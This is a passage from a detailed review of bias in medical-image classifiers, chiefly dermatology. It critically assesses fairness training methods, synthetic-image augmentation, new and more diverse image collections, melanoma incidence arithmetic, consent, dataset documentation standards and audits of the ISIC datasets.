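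Developers usually can't test a product at every hospital that will buy it, so Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing a network using only the original data. They tested the rules across 42 combinations of outside collection, label and attribute. Choosing the network with the least information about patients' groups led to smaller gaps elsewhere, on average, than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. Adversarial unlearning also had the smallest average gap of the six methods.

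This is the best support so far for unlearning, but it is weaker than the published p-values suggest. One p-value is below 10⁻⁹³, which is impossible for 42 combinations with the test the researchers used. They seem to have treated 1,000 random resamples of those combinations as separate results. The combinations also share hospitals and patients. The outside tests covered only chest X-rays, so they don't show whether a skin classifier made fair on one clinic's images would stay fair at another.

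### A 2026 framework for equal certainty

On 27 August 2026, Yesil Science reported in *New Algorithm Cuts Missed Diagnosis Gaps* (2026) that a training framework, CMAC-MMD, narrowed gaps in missed diagnoses without lowering overall accuracy. The work had just appeared in the journal *npj Digital Medicine*. Zhang, Dunn and colleagues (2025) had explained the method in a preprint the previous December, *Intersectional Fairness in Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Disease Classification*.

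The framework uses a model that matches images with written descriptions. For each training image, it measures how much closer the image is to the correct description than to the best wrong one. A large difference indicates high confidence, and a difference near zero indicates a borderline case. The framework adds a penalty to the usual loss when the distribution of these differences varies between patient groups. Because the penalty compares whole distributions, it also applies when two groups have the same average but one has more borderline cases.

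The skin experiment used HAM10000 and six groups that combined age and sex. It did not examine skin tone. The gap in the table is the difference in sensitivity between the best and worst groups.

| Training method | AUROC | Sensitivity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Resampling | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| Reweighting | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| GroupDRO | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| Adversarial unlearning | 0.96 | 0.42 |
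| Adversarial unlearning within each diagnosis | 0.97 | 0.27 |
| CMAC-MMD | 0.97 | 0.26 |

CMAC-MMD reduced the gap the most, but plain reweighting achieved more than 90% of that reduction with the same AUROC. The news item highlights that the framework needs no details about the patient once it is in use, which is also true of reweighting. CMAC-MMD had a clearer lead on a measure that combines missed cancers with false alarms (0.058, compared with 0.081 for reweighting and 0.146 for ordinary training).

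The gap also depends on very few patients. The test images included 13 cancers in women aged 40 or under and eight in men of that age. The model with ordinary training missed five of the women's cancers and three of the men's, and the model trained with CMAC-MMD missed two of each. The preprint's counts of missed cancers imply that the gap fell from 0.28 to 0.20, not from 0.50 to 0.26, and the preprint doesn't explain the difference. Across all groups, missed cancers fell from 64 to 46 out of 379.

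Zhang and colleagues then tested the model on about 12,000 images from BCN20000, a collection from Barcelona. The sensitivity gap was 0.15 with CMAC-MMD and 0.23 with ordinary training, while the AUROCs were almost the same (0.76 and 0.77). So some of the benefit carried over to another hospital. They didn't report how reweighting did on these images, so it is unclear whether a hospital would gain anything by using CMAC-MMD, the more complicated method, instead.

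In a second experiment, on detecting glaucoma from eye photographs, the sensitivity gap fell from 0.41 to 0.31. But the model trained with CMAC-MMD missed 521 of 721 patients with glaucoma, compared with 549 after ordinary training. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis*, cut the differences in accuracy between groups by 69 per cent, but overall accuracy was 53 per cent, close to that of random guessing, which would be right about half the time in every group and so have no gap.

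## Filling the gaps with synthetic images, from 2021

Rebalancing can only show a classifier the same 60 photographs of cancer on type VI skin more often. With a generative model, developers can make as many new images as a training set lacks. Researchers disagree about whether those images add anything that the original photographs did not contain.

### Recolouring, adversarial generators and diffusion models

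The simplest method recolours a real photograph. A program darkens the skin but keeps the lesion's shape and structure, so a photograph of a melanoma on pale skin becomes an image of the same melanoma on brown skin.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other: a generator that turns random numbers into whole images, and a discriminator that tries to distinguish those images from real ones. Shabu, Ansari and Aslam (2026), in *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias*, note that this training can be unstable and that the generator may end up producing only a narrow range of images. GANs have made photorealistic images of skin disease, but according to Sagers, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting medical image classifiers with synthetic data from latent diffusion models*, nobody had shown that those images meaningfully improve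 a classifier.

Most recent work uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. During training, a program takes a real image x and mixes it with random noise ε:

noisy image = √(1 − b) × x + √b × ε

Here b is the amount of noise, from 0 (no noise) to 1 (only noise). The network receives the noisy image, the value of b and a description such as "melanoma, type VI skin", and estimates the noise. The loss is the squared difference between its estimate and the real noise.

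To make a new image, the program starts with pure noise and a description. The network estimates the noise and the program removes some of it, and this repeats until a picture emerges. Shabu and colleagues used 30 steps. Developers can also leave some descriptions blank during training, which lets the model learn from images that nobody has diagnosed. During generation, the program can then compare its noise estimates with and without the description and exaggerate the difference, which makes the picture a more typical example of the disease.

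### Eye images with one group missing

In *Addressing AI Bias in Retinal Disease Diagnostics* (2020, published in a journal in 2021), Burlina, Joshi and colleagues deliberately created a gap in a training set. They used photographs of the retina to detect diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes) serious enough for referral to a doctor. The training set had diseased and healthy retinas from lighter-skinned people, but only healthy ones from darker-skinned people.

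The researchers trained a GAN on the same images. They gradually altered the pictures it generated of diseased retinas to look more like the retinas of darker-skinned people, while trying to keep the blood vessels and signs of disease unchanged. They added these pictures to the training set and tested the classifier on 400 real photographs, half of them from darker-skinned people.

With the generated images, accuracy rose from 60.5 to 71.5 per cent for the darker-skinned group and fell from 73.0 to 72.0 per cent for the lighter-skinned group. The classifier got 22 more of the 200 darker-skinned cases right, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

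This is good evidence that generated images can compensate for an extreme gap in training data, but it doesn't show that the GAN learned how the disease looks in darker retinas. In the original training set, every dark retina was healthy, so the classifier could learn that dark pigment meant no disease. Even unrealistic images of diseased dark retinas would contradict that rule. Removing the images of healthy dark retinas would also have kept the classifier from learning it.

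The group labels are uncertain too, because the dataset did not include race or skin colour. A clinician inferred the labels for 1,555 images from the retina's pigment, blood vessels and optic disc, and a network labelled the rest. The test used only images that the clinician had labelled.

### Adding generated skin images to real ones

Sagers's group first tried this on skin with DALL·E 2, a commercial image generator. For *Improving dermatology classifiers across populations using images generated by large diffusion models* (2022), they trained classifiers on images of lighter skin and tested them on darker skin, and the reverse. They compared training on the original photographs alone, with the "seed" photographs given to DALL·E 2 added, and with both the seeds and the generated images added. The second training set matters because the seeds alone could improve the results. They reported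 that the generated images helped, particularly for under-represented groups.

In the much larger 2023 study, Sagers and colleagues made 458,920 images with Stable Diffusion, an openly available diffusion model that they sometimes first fine-tuned on skin photographs. Some images came from a text description alone. For others, the model replaced the central quarter of a real photograph (inpainting), and sometimes then replaced the surroundings too.

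They first trained classifiers to distinguish among nine diseases in Fitzpatrick 17k and tested them on 360 real photographs. With 32 real photographs per disease, adding ten generated images for each real one raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points. This was about as good as training on 64 real photographs per disease, so adding 320 generated images helped roughly as much as adding 32 real ones. Adding 75 generated images for each real one brought no reliable further gain. With 228 real photographs per disease, the generated images made no significant difference.

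For skin tone, they used the biopsied lesions in DDI. They held back 96 real photographs, including 32 of darker skin, and used the other 560 to fine-tune the generator and train a cancer classifier. The table gives the classifier's accuracy with the best-performing type of generated image for each group. The last column shows the accuracy a program would get on all of DDI by calling every lesion benign.

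| Skin type | Real images only | Real and generated images | Every lesion called benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| I–II | 73.1% | 80.0% | 76.4% |
| III–IV | 70.0% | 81.9% | 69.3% |
| V–VI | 76.9% | 84.4% | 76.8% |

The original classifier was therefore hardly better than one that never detects cancer. The gain on darker skin was 12 more correct answers out of 160, from five training runs tested on the same 32 photographs. If those photographs were typical of DDI, about seven showed cancer. Only one comparison remained significant after correction for the number of tests, and its accuracies (17.9 and 31.3 per cent) match none of those in the table. Accuracy was also no lower on darker skin to begin with, so the experiment couldn't show whether generated images can close a gap.

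Sagers and colleagues concluded that collecting diverse real images was still the most important step.

### Gains inside and outside the original hospitals

Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, tested diffusion models on three kinds of medical image. Where they had labels for patient group or hospital, they generated equal numbers of images for each group or hospital. They kept the diseases in their original proportions and always tested on real images.

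The pathology task was to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. The researchers trained on tissue images from three hospitals and tested on 85,054 from another. Combining generated images with random colour changes raised accuracy by 48.5 per cent relative to training with neither. But the combination was only 3.2 per cent better than colour changes alone, so those changes produced most of the improvement. The hospitals stain their tissue differently, which probably explains why varying the colours helped so much.

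For chest X-rays, the generator and the classifier were both trained on CheXpert, and the classifier was then tested on 17,723 images from the NIH. Adding generated images raised the average AUROC by 5.2 per cent and reduced the gap between men and women by 44.6 per cent. On CheXpert, the gap between racial groups shrank by 31.7 per cent. The NIH images had no race labels, so it is unknown whether that improvement carried over.

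The skin experiment covered 27 conditions. The labelled photographs came from Hawaii and California, and the generator also learned from unlabelled ones from Australia and Colombia. For the best-known result, the researchers removed most of the men's cases from the training set, leaving 115 from men and 8,972 from women. Adding generated images raised sensitivity to high-risk conditions by 27.3 per cent on new American cases and 63.5 per cent on the Australian ones. In Australia, the gap between men and women shrank by a factor of 7.5.

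These figures are about sex, not skin tone. The Australian result may also be somewhat too favorable. The paper gives 6,639 images as the size of both the whole Australian dataset and the test set, so the generator may have trained on the test photographs, though without their diagnoses.

The 2023 preprint by Ktena and colleagues gives more detail on skin tone. They measured fairness across skin tones on the American test set, where 72 of the 1,349 cases had dark brown or black skin. Generated images either reduced the gap between skin tones or left it about the same. This is encouraging, but 72 cases spread over 27 conditions can include very few cancers, and they did not repeat the measurement on an external dataset.

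### Darker-skin images for the ISIC archive

In February 2026, Shabu and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to add images of darker skin to a set of 17,728 dermoscopic images from ISIC. They identified 1,407 images as skin types V and VI, fine-tuned the model on them and generated 808 more. A classifier trained with the added images was 92.1 per cent accurate, compared with 85.5 per cent without them.

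The two figures come from different test images. The original classifier was tested only on real images, and the new one on a mixture of real and generated ones, which may have been easier. The AUROC fell from 0.977 to 0.948. The task was to separate lesions of pigment cells, which include both melanomas and harmless moles, from all other lesions, not to detect cancer.

Shabu and colleagues reported a fairer comparison for a different task, outlining the lesion. On test images that were all real, the overlap between the network's outline and the correct one rose from 0.82 to 0.85 (1 is a perfect match). But they had fine-tuned the generator on all 1,407 images before splitting them into training and test sets, so some generated training images could have resembled real test images.

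They gave no results by skin tone and did not say how many test images showed darker skin. Their skin-tone labels are also doubtful. They calculated skin tone with the ordinary arctangent and found 1,352 images of type VI but only 55 of type V, so much of the "dark skin" the generator was trained on may have been pale skin with a bluish cast.

### Do generated images add information?

The main objection to synthetic images is that a generator trained on few examples of cancer in darker skin may not learn how it looks there, and may instead reproduce the disease as it appears on lighter skin against a darker background. For this reason, Morales-Forero and colleagues left artificially darkened images out of the training set for the classifiers they tested in Bogotá. They argued that darkening can't reproduce the textures, pigmentation and lesion patterns of darker skin, and may introduce misleading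 artefacts.

Synthetic images can make a classifier miss rashes on darker skin, as the earlier redness example shows. Suppose healthy lighter skin has an average redness of 6 and a rash raises it to 14, while healthy darker skin has an average redness of 2 and a rash raises it to 6. The best cut-offs, halfway between healthy and inflamed, are 10 for lighter skin and 4 for darker skin. A generator trained without images of rashes on darker skin might add the same 8 points there as on lighter skin, producing rashes with a redness of 10. A classifier trained on these images would set its cut-off for darker skin at 6 and miss about half of the real rashes.

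That is still better than the cut-off of 9.64 from training mostly on lighter skin, which would miss nearly all of them, so inaccurate images can help. But if the test set also contained generated rashes, the classifier would seem to work almost perfectly, so the test images need to be real.

Defenders of synthetic images reply that diseases share many signs across skin tones, and a generator can carry these over. It can also use photographs without a diagnosis, which an ordinary classifier can't, to learn what darker skin looks like. In that case the generated images give the classifier information it would not otherwise have had.

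The X-ray experiment suggests another benefit. Its generator used no unlabelled images and no NIH data, yet the classifier improved on NIH images. The generated X-rays can't have contained new facts about disease. Ktena and colleagues compare the effect of these images to regularisation, meaning methods that stop a network from fitting the peculiarities of its training set.

How much generated images help also depends on how many real ones there are. In a simplified example, Ktena and colleagues try to match a true frequency of 20 per cent using six real observations and a generator that wrongly produces 50 per cent. An estimate from the real observations alone has an average squared error of v = 0.2 × 0.8 / 6, or about 0.027, and the generator's squared error is g = 0.3², or 0.09. To minimise the squared error of the combined estimate, the generator should have a weight of

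v / (v + g) = 0.23

With 100 real observations, its best weight falls below 0.02. Sagers and colleagues similarly found that generated images helped when real ones were scarce and stopped helping as their number grew. Generated images are therefore most useful for groups with few real images, where developers are least able to check them.

One way to settle the dispute would be to train three versions of the same classifier, one with generated images, one with recoloured images and one with repeated real images, and compare their sensitivity on real, biopsied cancers in darker skin. The training data for both the generator and the classifiers should exclude those patients. Melanomas on the palms and soles would be a particularly useful test, because their appearance is hard for a generator to reproduce from melanomas elsewhere on the body.

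No published study here has close to the roughly 290 cancers per group needed to detect a moderate difference in sensitivity. Ktena and colleagues found that generated images helped more than oversampling in their experiment on sex. *Augmenting a prognostic deep learning system for referable diabetic retinopathy and maculopathy* is a study on predicting future eye disease. Its models trained with generated cases also did better on internal tests than those trained with repeated real cases, but the difference was not statistically significant.

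### Dermatologists' ratings and copied photographs

Ktena and colleagues asked three dermatologists to rate 488 generated skin images each. On average, the dermatologists considered only half of them good enough to diagnose. Their first diagnosis matched the disease the image was meant to show 56 per cent of the time, about the same as the 54 per cent that other dermatologists achieved on real photographs.

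This suggests the better images showed recognisable signs of disease. But the published ratings combine all skin tones, so they don't show whether cancers on darker skin looked right. In their 2026 study, Shabu and colleagues compared colours and textures by computer but did not ask any dermatologists to review the images.

A very realistic synthetic image may be a copy of a patient's photograph. Diffusion models can memorise training images, and the risk is greatest for rare diseases and groups because the model has few examples of them. A copy adds no new patient to the classifier's training set, and publishing it could expose private medical information.

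Ktena and colleagues had fewer than 50 melanomas in their training set. To check for copies, they displayed generated melanomas beside the training photographs with the most similar pixels, but this method could miss a copy that the model had flipped or shifted. Inpainting carries a more obvious risk because it leaves three-quarters of the original photograph in place.

Even when Sagers and colleagues replaced both the centre and the surroundings of a photograph, the new image stayed close to the original. The average distance between the embeddings of the two was 0.08, compared with 0.24 for two random real photographs. Ten images generated from one photograph are therefore more like ten variations on one patient than ten new patients. Ktena and colleagues do not claim that their generated images are anonymous, and they recommend labelling any synthetic image added to a database so that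 later users can tell it is synthetic.

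## Collecting and documenting new images, from 2020

Rebalancing and image generation rely on patients already in the training set, so researchers have also looked for new ones. Clinics in countries that had supplied few images photographed their own patients for *PAD-UFES-20* (Pacheco, Lima and colleagues, 2020), from Brazil, and *PASSION for Dermatology* (Gottfrois, Gröger and colleagues, 2024), from four African countries. Google recruited volunteers for its Skin Condition Image Network (SCIN), described in *Crowdsourcing Dermatology Images with Google Search Ads* (Ward, Li and colleagues, 2024). For *Bias in Dermatological Datasets* (Ruga, Zumpano and colleagues, 2025), an Italian team searched older archives for melanomas and moles on darker skin and named the resulting collection Pipsqueak. *DermAI* (Bezerra, Thyago and colleagues, 2025) describes a phone app that rejects poor photographs,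 which doctors and students used at a Brazilian university hospital.

| Collection | Images | People photographed | Basis of the diagnosis | Types V and VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAD-UFES-20 | 2,298 | Patients of a free skin-surgery programme | Biopsy for every cancer, mostly dermatologists' agreement for the rest | 0.7% |
| PASSION | 4,901 | Clinic patients, many of them children | Examination and follow-up | 44% of test images |
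| SCIN | 10,408 | US adults searching the web about their skin | Dermatologists' opinion of the photographs | 6% by dermatologists' estimate, 16% by self-report |
| Pipsqueak | 16 | Patients already in older archives | The archives' own labels | All |
| DermAI | 3,401 | Hospital patients | Dermatologist's judgement, with biopsy for suspicious lesions | Not reported |

The papers describe the work involved but not the budgets, so costs can only be compared roughly.

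### Clinics in Brazil, Africa and India

The programme behind PAD-UFES-20 treats people who can't afford private care in 11 country towns in Espírito Santo state. Many of the towns had no internet access, so the team's phone app saved photographs to a local server and uploaded them later. Up to three senior dermatologists examined each lesion, and medical students supervised by two senior plastic surgeons removed suspected tumours. The clinics were already providing this care, so the dataset mainly required adding software, photography and record checks.

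Many of the patients had worked for years on farms in strong sun. Most were descended from European immigrants, which explains why the collection has so few images of darker skin even though the country's population is very mixed. Only 52 images show melanoma. A larger version, PAD-UFES-20+, has 16,318 samples from 6,063 patients, according to *PRISM*. If the mix of skin types has stayed the same, about 120 samples show darker skin.

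PASSION has far more images of darker skin, but no category for skin cancer. Local dermatologists in Madagascar, Guinea, Malawi and Tanzania photographed patients with ordinary phones from 2020 to 2023. The images mostly show eczema, fungal infections and scabies. A network trained on them had a balanced accuracy of 0.72 for skin type III, 0.66 for type IV, 0.70 for type V and 0.73 for type VI, so accuracy did not fall steadily as skin got darker.

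Gottfrois and colleagues also compared training sets of equal size from two collection centres and from all three, counting Malawi and Tanzania as one centre. On test images from all three, balanced accuracy was 0.61 after training on two centres and 0.68 after training on three. Adding a centre therefore helped even without adding images. Age may explain part of the gain, because the patients from Malawi and Tanzania were all children.

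Many African countries have fewer than one dermatologist per million people, so a method that needs a dermatologist present for every photograph can't expand very far. In *eSkinHealth* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), nurses and community health workers instead used tablets to photograph 1,639 cases in rural clinics in Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana. Two dermatologists diagnosed cases remotely, and a third helped settle disagreements. Some suspected cases of two infections, Buruli ulcer and yaws, were checked with laboratory or rapid tests.

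The best network tested on eSkinHealth was a foundation model pretrained on over two million skin images. Its balanced accuracy across the 24 most common diseases was 42 per cent, well above the roughly 4 per cent expected from guessing but too low for clinical use.

Madarkar, Madarkar and colleagues (2025) collected the 5,450 photographs in *DermaCon-IN* from 3,002 patients in South India, without outside funding. Most of the patients had type III or IV skin, and few had tumours. The team excluded patients whose diagnosis was ambiguous, so a classifier will probably score better on these images than on all patients at the same clinics.

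### Volunteers from web searches

For SCIN, Google showed advertisements to US adults who used a phone to search for one of about 3,000 phrases, such as "rash pictures". About 14 per cent of those who saw an advertisement clicked on it, and 6 per cent of those who clicked sent photographs. Google received 5,749 submissions in 251 days, and 5,033 remained after filtering. Nearly all the submissions showed real skin conditions.

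The method reaches people much earlier than a clinic does. Of the contributors who said when their problem had started, 54 per cent said within the past week. But the dermatologists who labelled the images never met the contributors. When a single dermatologist saw only the photographs, they could diagnose 59 per cent of submissions. When three dermatologists also had ten answers about the person and the symptoms, they could diagnose 93 per cent. Ward and colleagues added the extra dermatologists and the answers at the same time, so the comparison can't show how much the answers alone helped.

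SCIN adds few cases of skin cancer. About 24 of the 2,835 submissions with a usable diagnosis (0.85 per cent) were malignant. If 6 per cent of those showed darker skin, as in the whole collection, SCIN would contain one or two cancers on darker skin. Advertisements aimed at searches about changing moles might find more, but contributors would still need a biopsy.

The two estimates of how common darker skin is, 6 and 16 per cent, differ partly because only half the contributors reported their own skin type, and partly because they answered a question about burning and tanning, whereas dermatologists judged a photograph. By either estimate, the collection is more varied than PAD-UFES-20. But Black, Asian and Hispanic people made up a smaller share of contributors than of the US population, and fewer than 1.5 per cent of contributors had skin at steps 8 to 10 of the Monk scale. Ward and colleagues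 say that covering the whole scale would require collecting images more globally or over-sampling.

### Old archives and guided photography

Searching old archives takes little effort, but it can yield very few usable images of darker skin. To build the Pipsqueak dataset, Ruga and colleagues searched seven archives, including ISIC, HAM10000 and Fitzpatrick 17k, and found nine melanomas and seven harmless lesions on darker skin. All nine melanomas came from Fitzpatrick 17k, which has 206 malignant images of darker skin, but the team excluded other cancers and repeated views of the same lesion. Pipsqueak contains no new patients, so anyone who trains a classifier on Fitzpatrick 17k and tests it on Pipsqueak is reusing training images in the test.

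The team then made 80 images by rotating, resizing and brightening the 16. Their classifier found six of the nine melanomas in the originals but only five of 45 in the enlarged set. Both sets showed the same nine melanomas, so the lower detection rate can't mean that melanoma on darker skin is harder to recognise than the first test suggested. Either the alterations caused the classifier to miss more melanomas or the team had changed the classifier. Ruga and colleagues conclude that altered copies can't replace images from new patients.

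The DermAI app is meant to improve each photograph as it is taken. It shows a guide for centring the lesion, and users hold the phone about 5 centimetres away. A small network checks sharpness, blur, exposure and compression, and the app prompts the user to retake the photograph if the quality is poor. Doctors avoid marking the skin beforehand, which keeps ink out of the image.

Networks trained on PAD-UFES-20 had an average accuracy of 0.75 on new images from that collection and 0.50 on DermAI. Networks trained on DermAI scored 0.72 on PAD-UFES-20 and 0.80 on new DermAI images. This suggests that some of what networks learn from DermAI also applies to images from another Brazilian clinic. But according to the paper, DermAI's 3,401 images show 200 lesions, an average of 17 images each. The 0.80 is too high if images of the same lesion were used for both training and testing, and the paper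 doesn't say whether they were.

The paper describes a wide range of skin tones but doesn't report results or the app's rejection rate by skin type. The rejection rates matter because a quality checker trained mostly on photographs of pale skin could misclassify photographs of dark skin as underexposed and reject images the collection needs.

### How many people it takes to find 500 melanomas

In the US, 22.3 people per 100,000 developed melanoma each year from 2019 to 2023, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Statistics at a Glance*. Among non-Hispanic Black people, the rate was 1.1. The number of Black people who would have 500 melanomas in a year is therefore

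500 / (1.1 / 100,000) ≈ 45 million

That is more than the country's entire non-Hispanic Black population of roughly 40 million. The campaign group AIM at Melanoma reports in *Facts & Statistics* that the rate is 34 times as high in non-Hispanic white people, so about 1.3 million of them would have the same number.

These figures are rough because race is an imperfect guide to skin type and the rates are adjusted for age, so a younger population would have fewer cases. A hospital network serving two million Black residents could expect about 22 melanomas a year among them. At that rate, it would need 23 years to collect 500 cases if every patient took part, and 46 if half did.

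Acral lentiginous melanoma, which typically grows on palms and soles and under nails, is rarer still. *Acral lentiginous melanoma incidence by sex, race, ethnicity, and stage* (2023) gives a rate of 1.8 cases per million a year among non-Hispanic Black people. At that rate, collecting 500 cases would take about seven years even if every Black American patient took part. The rate is only about a sixth of the group's overall melanoma rate, which seems to conflict with Adamson's statement that most melanomas in darker skin are acral. The two aren't directly comparable, because other types of melanoma also grow on palms and soles, and cancer registries often don't record the type.

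Rarity matters most for a collection that is meant to match the population. *Over 112,000 Americans Estimated to Be Diagnosed with Invasive Melanoma in 2026* (Levy, 2026) reports the American Cancer Society's projection for the year. At the current rate, about 440 of those cases would be in Black patients. A population-matched collection would need about 127,000 melanomas to include 500 from Black patients, more than the projected US total for the year. A matched collection with as many melanomas as HAM10000 (1,113) would include about four from Black patients.

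Curators who over-sample could instead keep all 500 melanomas from darker skin and choose another 500 from lighter skin. That would be enough to test a classifier, since by the earlier estimate it takes about 290 cancers in each group to detect a drop in sensitivity from 0.8 to 0.7. The remaining 210 in each group could be used for training.

The over-sampled set gives a misleading average unless researchers correct for how it was built. Suppose a classifier's sensitivity is 0.9 on lighter skin and 0.6 on darker skin. The over-sampled set gives an overall figure of 0.75. If darker skin accounts for 0.4 per cent of melanomas in the population, the true overall figure is

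0.996 × 0.9 + 0.004 × 0.6 ≈ 0.899

Researchers can make this correction if the curators publish their sampling rule. They can't do the reverse, because four melanomas are too few to measure the 0.6. Researchers can also calculate the share of flagged lesions that are cancer from sensitivity, specificity and the real cancer rate. Over-sampling is therefore better for testing rare cancers, though a matched set is better for learning what a clinic will see.

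Over-sampling can also lead a classifier to use signs of the hospital to predict cancer, if the extra cancers on darker skin all come from one specialist centre. Curators therefore need to collect harmless lesions on darker skin from the same clinics as the cancers, with the same cameras.

Countries with mostly Black populations seem like better places to look for melanomas on dark skin. Nigeria has over 200 million people, who would have more than 2,000 melanomas a year at the US rate for Black people. The actual rate may differ, and cases are difficult to find where there is fewer than one dermatologist per million people.

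### Biopsies and visual diagnoses

A biopsy gives a better label, but doctors biopsy only lesions they find suspicious. Suppose they see 1,000 lesions, of which 50 are cancer. They biopsy 45 of the cancers and 155 harmless lesions that look suspicious. A classifier correctly labels half of these 155 as harmless, and 95 per cent of the other 795 harmless lesions. Its specificity is 0.50 on the biopsied lesions alone and 0.88 on all 1,000.

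The five cancers that the doctors overlooked are missing from a biopsy-only collection and mislabelled as benign in one labelled by eye. They make up only 0.5 per cent of the benign labels, but a tenth of the cancers.

The choice also determines which diseases a collection covers. Ward and colleagues report that tumours of all kinds make up 93 per cent of Diverse Dermatology Images and 5 per cent of SCIN. *SkinCon* (2023) notes that biopsies verified every diagnosis in Diverse Dermatology Images. Requiring a biopsy would exclude most rashes and infections, which doctors usually diagnose without one.

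As a compromise, PAD-UFES-20 and DermAI use biopsies for suspected cancers and a dermatologist's judgement for the rest. In PAD-UFES-20, biopsies confirmed all the cancers but only 25 per cent of the mole images and 6 per cent of those showing seborrhoeic keratoses, which are common harmless growths. Photographing the untreated lesions again after several months would catch some overlooked cancers but would require another visit.

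### Consent, privacy and who benefits

The clinics behind PAD-UFES-20, PASSION and DermAI asked patients for consent. SCIN's volunteers consented online, after a warning that someone might recognise them from a public image. People who copy photographs from a web atlas can't ask for consent because they have no contact with the patients.

Google's contractors covered faces, tattoos and landmarks in SCIN's images. The team also deleted camera metadata and removed photographs that already appeared on the web. The licence forbids users from trying to identify contributors. These steps lower the risk of identification, but nobody can recall an image after someone downloads it.

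Privacy rules can remove the information that fairness tests need. SCIN hides or merges personal details when fewer than ten people share a combination of them. If a collection has 30 people from one ethnic group, spread over two sexes and six age bands, each combination has 2.5 people on average. Most of that group's details would be hidden or merged, while a group of 3,000 people would keep most of theirs. One solution is to keep the full details on a secure server and let approved researchers run their tests there. Madarkar and colleagues also warn that covering faces for privacy may make diseases of the face harder to learn.

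Consent from each patient doesn't settle what a community or country should get in return. Critics of global health research call it "data colonialism" when poorer countries supply data and institutions elsewhere gain the publications, patents and products. The new collections address this complaint to different degrees. PAD-UFES-20's patients received free treatment, and its team published the software. The photographs in eSkinHealth helped dermatologists diagnose the patients in them. Local doctors co-authored both African papers.

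A Swiss foundation funded PASSION, and the paper covers consent and ethics approval but no arrangement for sharing later benefits. It expresses the hope that the images will help to train medical staff and support remote care in the region. That is plausible, because a program that recognises scabies and fungal infections in children would be most useful where they are common. But releasing the images doesn't oblige anyone to build such a program, maintain it or make it affordable there.

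Licences can help only a little. DermaCon-IN's forbids commercial use, which keeps both foreign and Indian companies from selling products built on it. A contract could give the contributing clinics a say over access, a share of any income or free use of the resulting software. It would also slow down researchers who can now just download the files, which is a real drawback when so few images exist.

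### Datasheets, CLEAR Derm and STANDING Together

A user can correct for over-sampling or weak labels only if the curators have recorded them. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a general format for such records in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). In a datasheet, the curators state why they made the collection, what it contains, how they gathered and labelled it, what they removed, which uses are suitable, and who will distribute and maintain it. A datasheet for skin images should show, for example, whether the "healthy" examples came from another hospital and whether anyone biopsied the moles.

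In 2022, an ISIC working group published CLEAR Derm, a 25-item checklist for papers about skin-image classifiers. The group asks authors to describe the cameras, image types and artefacts, and to report patients' skin tone and how they assessed it. Authors are also asked to explain how they split the images, who assigned the labels and whether pathology confirmed the cancers. The group also asks for external tests, an assessment of bias and a way for outsiders to test the algorithm.

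STANDING Together, an international project covering all health data, published 29 recommendations in December 2024. Eighteen are about what curators should document, including which groups are present, which are missing and why, how attributes such as ethnicity were recorded, and any known biases. The other 11 are for people who use the data and, unlike a datasheet, include steps to take when there are gaps. Data users should identify in advance the groups that a product might harm, measure its performance for those groups and report what the data can't show.

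All three are voluntary, and a completed form doesn't make a collection fair. A curator could comply fully by reporting that a collection has no images of type VI skin. A developer would at least know about the gap before training a classifier on the collection.

There is little evidence on compliance. Ruga and colleagues cite a review in *The Lancet Digital Health* of public skin-cancer collections, published before CLEAR Derm, which found that ethnicity was recorded for 1.3 per cent of images and Fitzpatrick type for 2.1 per cent. Some newer collections do better. PASSION and SCIN report skin types, and DermaCon-IN has a datasheet and both Fitzpatrick and Monk labels. But these few collections come from teams who set out to improve diversity, so they are weak evidence of ordinary practice.

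Even basic counts can be unreliable. DermAI's paper reports 608 malignant images, but its counts for the three cancers it lists add up to 649. The comparison table in DermaCon-IN's paper lists 1,612 images for PAD-UFES-20, which has 2,298. Ruga and colleagues give the size of Fitzpatrick 17k as 16,577 images, but the skin-type counts they list for it add up to 4,316.

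## Auditing whole image collections, from 2020

A datasheet depends on what the curators know and write down. In a dataset audit, researchers examine the collection itself for gaps, duplicates, wrong labels or shortcuts, usually before anyone trains a classifier on it. The first audits of public skin collections counted what the records contained and searched for duplicate files. Later audits have tested whether a recorded detail, such as the year of a photograph, could reveal the diagnosis, or estimated which patients and diseases the collections lack.

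### What public skin-cancer collections record

The figures on missing skin types that Ruga and colleagues cite come from *Characteristics of publicly available skin cancer image datasets* (Wen, Khan and colleagues, 2021). The team searched the medical literature and the web for skin-cancer images that anyone could download, and two reviewers examined the images and records in each collection. ISIC had reused many images from one contest to the next, so the team grouped ISIC's images by original source to avoid counting them twice. They found 21 open collections containing 106,950 images.

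Curators had recorded age, sex and body site for about three-quarters of the images, but skin type for only 2,236. The curators of another collection did not label its images individually but stated that all 200 showed skin type II or III. Of these 2,436 images, ten showed type V and one showed type VI.

The true number in the 21 collections could be higher, because the other images have no recorded skin type. The three collections with recorded skin types came from Brazil and Portugal, so their proportions are a poor guide to those at ISIC's hospitals in Australia, Austria, Spain and the United States. The review doesn't cover Fitzpatrick 17k or the later collections designed to include darker skin.

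Wen and colleagues found a biopsy result for 69 per cent of the malignant images, so nearly a third of the cancer labels had weaker support or none on record. Only eight collections included a count of the people photographed. Those eight held 48,419 images of 5,130 people, about nine each, and the reviewers could not tell how many were repeat photographs of the same lesion.

### Copied files in the ISIC contests

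Cassidy, Kendrick and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of the ISIC image datasets*, searched the datasets from ISIC's 2016 to 2020 contests for duplicate images. Their software compared the files' checksums, short codes that match only if the files' contents are identical. A resized copy has a different checksum, so the team also used file names to identify 2,074 shrunken images in the 2019 training set, and matched them to the originals by ISIC number. They then deleted every training copy of any image that appeared in a test set, and kept one copy of each image that was repeated only across training sets.

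| Contest | Training images | Deleted | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 900 | 826 | 74 |
| 2017 | 2,000 | 801 | 1,199 |
| 2018 | 10,015 | 10,015 | 0 |
| 2019 | 25,331 | 2,235 | 23,096 |
| 2020 | 33,126 | 433 | 32,693 |
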